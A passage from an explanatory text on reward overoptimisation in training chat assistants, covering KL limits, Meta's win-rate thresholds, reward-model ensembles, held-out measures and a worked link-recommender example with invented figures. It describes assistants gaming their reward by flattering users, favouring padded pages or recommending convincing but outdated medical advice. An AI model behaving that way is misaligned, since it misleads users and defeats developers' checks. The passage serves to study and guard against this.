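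Limits on KL divergence can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one of the same size. The extra goodbyes in Meta's most heavily optimised version required a divergence of only about 0.02, whereas choosing the best of four replies can produce one of about 0.64. A limit loose enough to allow much useful training would therefore have allowed the goodbyes too.

After a failed release, Nie and colleagues, who develop chat characters at Meta, set a limit on how often their reward model should rate a new version's replies above the old ones. For the twelfth version, it rated the new replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on conversations with internal testers. When Meta released this version to users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim to keep the rate below 65% and treat a large gap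 between the two figures as a warning. Later versions did better, but one failure among eight releases is weak evidence for a precise limit.

Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score only if the models agree. Suppose three models all give a sound reply a 6, but score a strange reply 10, 7 and 2. The strange reply has the higher average, but a rule that uses the lowest score picks the sound one. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that such cautious rules always reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning compared with a single reward model. In their experiments, adding a small penalty for drift from the original model prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

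Their experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. Some runs also included 25% label noise, but noise is a milder problem than labels that consistently favour the wrong thing. Several models trained on reading time would all learn to score padding highly, so their agreement would not show that a response was good.

### Keeping one measure out of training

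If a reward contains an error, training that raises the reward tends to raise the error too. Any other measure with the same error will also rise, making the result look good. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when its A/B test included the thumbs-up ratings it had just trained on. A developer can detect the error only with a measure that doesn't share it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a high score from a reward model is not enough, and that developers need human judgments that weren't used in training.

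Testing a model on conversations kept out of its training data is only a partial safeguard. It can show whether the model does well only on conversations it has seen. Nie and colleagues did this, but their annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and their live tests measured engagement, so neither the rankings nor the live tests could show whether engaging replies were good for people.

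Even if a company never trains on a measure, the measure can lose its independence if the company uses it to choose every release. Suppose a company surveys users of 20 candidate versions and releases the one with the highest satisfaction. Part of the winner's lead is probably luck, which a survey of new people would remove, but they could share the first group's biases, such as a tendency to rate flattering versions higher. After a year of monthly releases, the company would have selected for flattery 12 times without training on the survey.

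The measure is safer as a veto, where the company picks a version by other means and then checks that satisfaction hasn't fallen. This works only if a failure has consequences, because otherwise the company can keep submitting bad versions until one passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. A second survey that asks different questions, and whose results the development team doesn't see until the end of the year, would show whether the first still measured satisfaction reliably.

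### An assistant that recommends links

Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant that answers questions by recommending web pages, and the developer logs how long users stay on them. The figures in this example are invented.

For each recommendation, the developer records the question, the assistant's description of the page, the type of task, the device and the page's length. It times the visit from when the page has loaded until the user returns. If the user never comes back, it records the time as missing rather than as a very long visit. It also records what the user does next, which Facebook's 2014 filter could not use. A user who returns after five seconds probably didn't get an answer if they reword the question, but may have if they ask about something else.

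The developer then groups visits by task, device and page length, and sets each group's cutoff for a quick return so that the shortest tenth of visits fall below it. If typical visits last 40 seconds for how-to articles and 8 seconds for unit conversions, with the same spread on a log scale, the cutoffs might be about 14 and 3 seconds. The developer should calculate the cutoffs from visits made before training began. If it recalculated them every month, an assistant that favoured padded pages would gradually make long visits look normal.

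A visit earns full credit once it passes the cutoff, and more time adds nothing. A quick return followed by a reworded question earns no credit, and the developer leaves other quick returns out of training. The developer also watches for pages with too many quick returns. A normal page should have about 20 in 200 visits, and chance would seldom produce more than 30. If a page has more than 30, the developer stops training on visits to it until a person has looked at the page.

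To measure value separately, the developer recruits 20,000 users at random and pays them to answer questions, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* suggests for recommenders. Payment makes people less likely to tire of surveys and stop answering. Half of this panel uses the version in training and half stays on the original. The next day, the developer asks each person whether one randomly chosen recommendation gave them what they needed and was worth their time. The developer asks even if the person didn't click on it or come back. It doesn't train on any of the answers. Paid users may be more attentive than others, so the developer also asks a smaller unpaid sample.

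Before training starts, the developer decides to continue only while the panel's answers rule out a fall in satisfaction of more than two percentage points. With 10,000 answers from each half of the panel and about 70% satisfied, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Training therefore stops if the measured fall exceeds about 0.7 points.

| Check | Visits that earn full credit | Quick returns | Satisfied, new version | Satisfied, original | Decision |
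|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 8% | 70.9% | 70.0% | Continue |
| Second | 94% | 6% | 69.8% | 70.0% | Continue |
| Third | 96% | 4% | 68.9% | 70.0% | Stop |

At the third check, the logs show the best results so far, but satisfaction may have fallen by as much as 2.4 points, so the developer goes back to the version from the second check. Even if satisfaction hasn't changed, chance alone would produce an apparent fall large enough to stop training about one time in eight.

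The assistant could still pass by recommending pages that are convincing but wrong. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant links to a clear, reassuring but outdated article. The user reads it for a minute, doesn't ask again, and tells the panel the next day that it was just what they needed. This would register as a success in both the logs and the survey, because both depend on what the user believes.

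To catch such errors, the developer would need experts to check a random sample of the recommended pages. If 1% of recommendations were dangerously wrong, a sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one. But it would be too small to show reliably whether training had doubled the rate, since the average number of errors would rise only from about five to about ten. To detect that change, the developer would need several thousand checks, or a sample concentrated on medical and other high-stakes questions.
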